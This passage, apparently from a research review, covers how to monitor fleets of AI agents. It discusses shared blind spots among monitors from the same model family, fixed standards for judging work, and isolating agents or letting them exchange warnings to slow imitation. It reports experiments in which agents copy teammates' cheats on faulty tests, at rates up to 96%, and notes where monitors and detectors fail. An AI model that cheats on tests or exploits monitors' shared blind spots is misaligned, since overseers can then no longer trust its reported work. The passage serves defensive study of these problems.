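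These percentages are only suggestive. The model that read the transcripts had access to each program's outcome, which may have influenced what it looked for. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A safety lead can restore attention that the team has lost, but because it is also a copy, it can't detect problems that all the copies miss.

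### Monitors from another model family

Using a different model as the monitor can reduce shared blind spots, and several of the studies above measured how much this helps. The gain is modest with *SynthAVE*'s correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Five monitors would be worth 1.6 independent votes if they came from one family and 2.1 if each came from a different one.

The benefit of using different models may be smaller for the strongest ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but Hossain and colleagues found that they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five small open models to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, a majority of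 the three models above alone was right on 93.3% of the same questions.

All of these judges rated text or answers. None of the experiments measured how often monitors from different model families miss the same misconduct in agents' logs, which an operator would need to know. Families also differ in how readily they cheat and how often they report cheating, which is another reason to mix them, though those rankings may change. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

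### A standard that the fleet can't shift

Comparing each agent with a fixed rule, rather than with the other agents, prevents widespread cheating from being treated as normal. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer rejected all but one of the cheats, which is good evidence that this can work even when the reviewer and the cheater are copies. However, the cheats in that experiment were easy to define, and the majority of the fleet had no influence on the verdict.

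The standard also has to be correct. The faulty test was a fixed external standard. So was the automatic check against the visible tests, which labelled work as "accepted", and that label encouraged agents to cheat. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but did not try this. A standard can also become outdated. The activation-based detector AcMAS, for example, flagged every normal agent after the task changed.

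An operator who tests monitors on cases with known answers to measure their error rates can also look for shared blind spots by counting how often monitors miss the same cases. Hossain and colleagues recommend this for judges in general. Some of the cases should come from real incidents or from people who don't know how the monitors work.

### Limiting what copies see, and acting early

Agents can't copy cheating they haven't seen. Only 2 of 314 agents cheated in large teams where the record was empty and no honest teammates were visibly failing the test. Starting a new conversation also reduces imitation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared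 with 32% if it had not.

Isolating agents loses some of the benefit of working together, though how much depends on the task. Anthropic had 45 agents that shared a forum search software for security flaws, and compared them with agents that searched the same software independently. The cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the independent ones found 21, but the cooperating agents used about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, they found about the same number of flaws for the amount of text used. Isolation would probably do more harm to work in which agents have to build on one another's results.

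Complete isolation would also block warnings from honest agents, which were among the most effective remedies that Vaid tested. When the record showed an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents copied it, but only 18 of 84 did so after an honest agent warned in the chat that the test was faulty. In the networks, cheating reached 12% with warnings and 30% without them. An operator could therefore let agents exchange warnings but not see each other's code until someone has checked it.

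After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. When a line in the record showed that an audit had later overturned the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

Most of the detectors described earlier would be too slow to stop other agents from copying a deviant. The sequential test that needed about 223 steps to find one deviant among 10,000 agents would give the others many chances to read and copy its work. To prevent imitation, an operator has to check each submission before other agents can see it, and keep it out of the shared record if it fails. Vaid's reviewer checked submissions, but rejected code stayed visible, so the experiment doesn't show how much cheating would have remained if the system had removed it.
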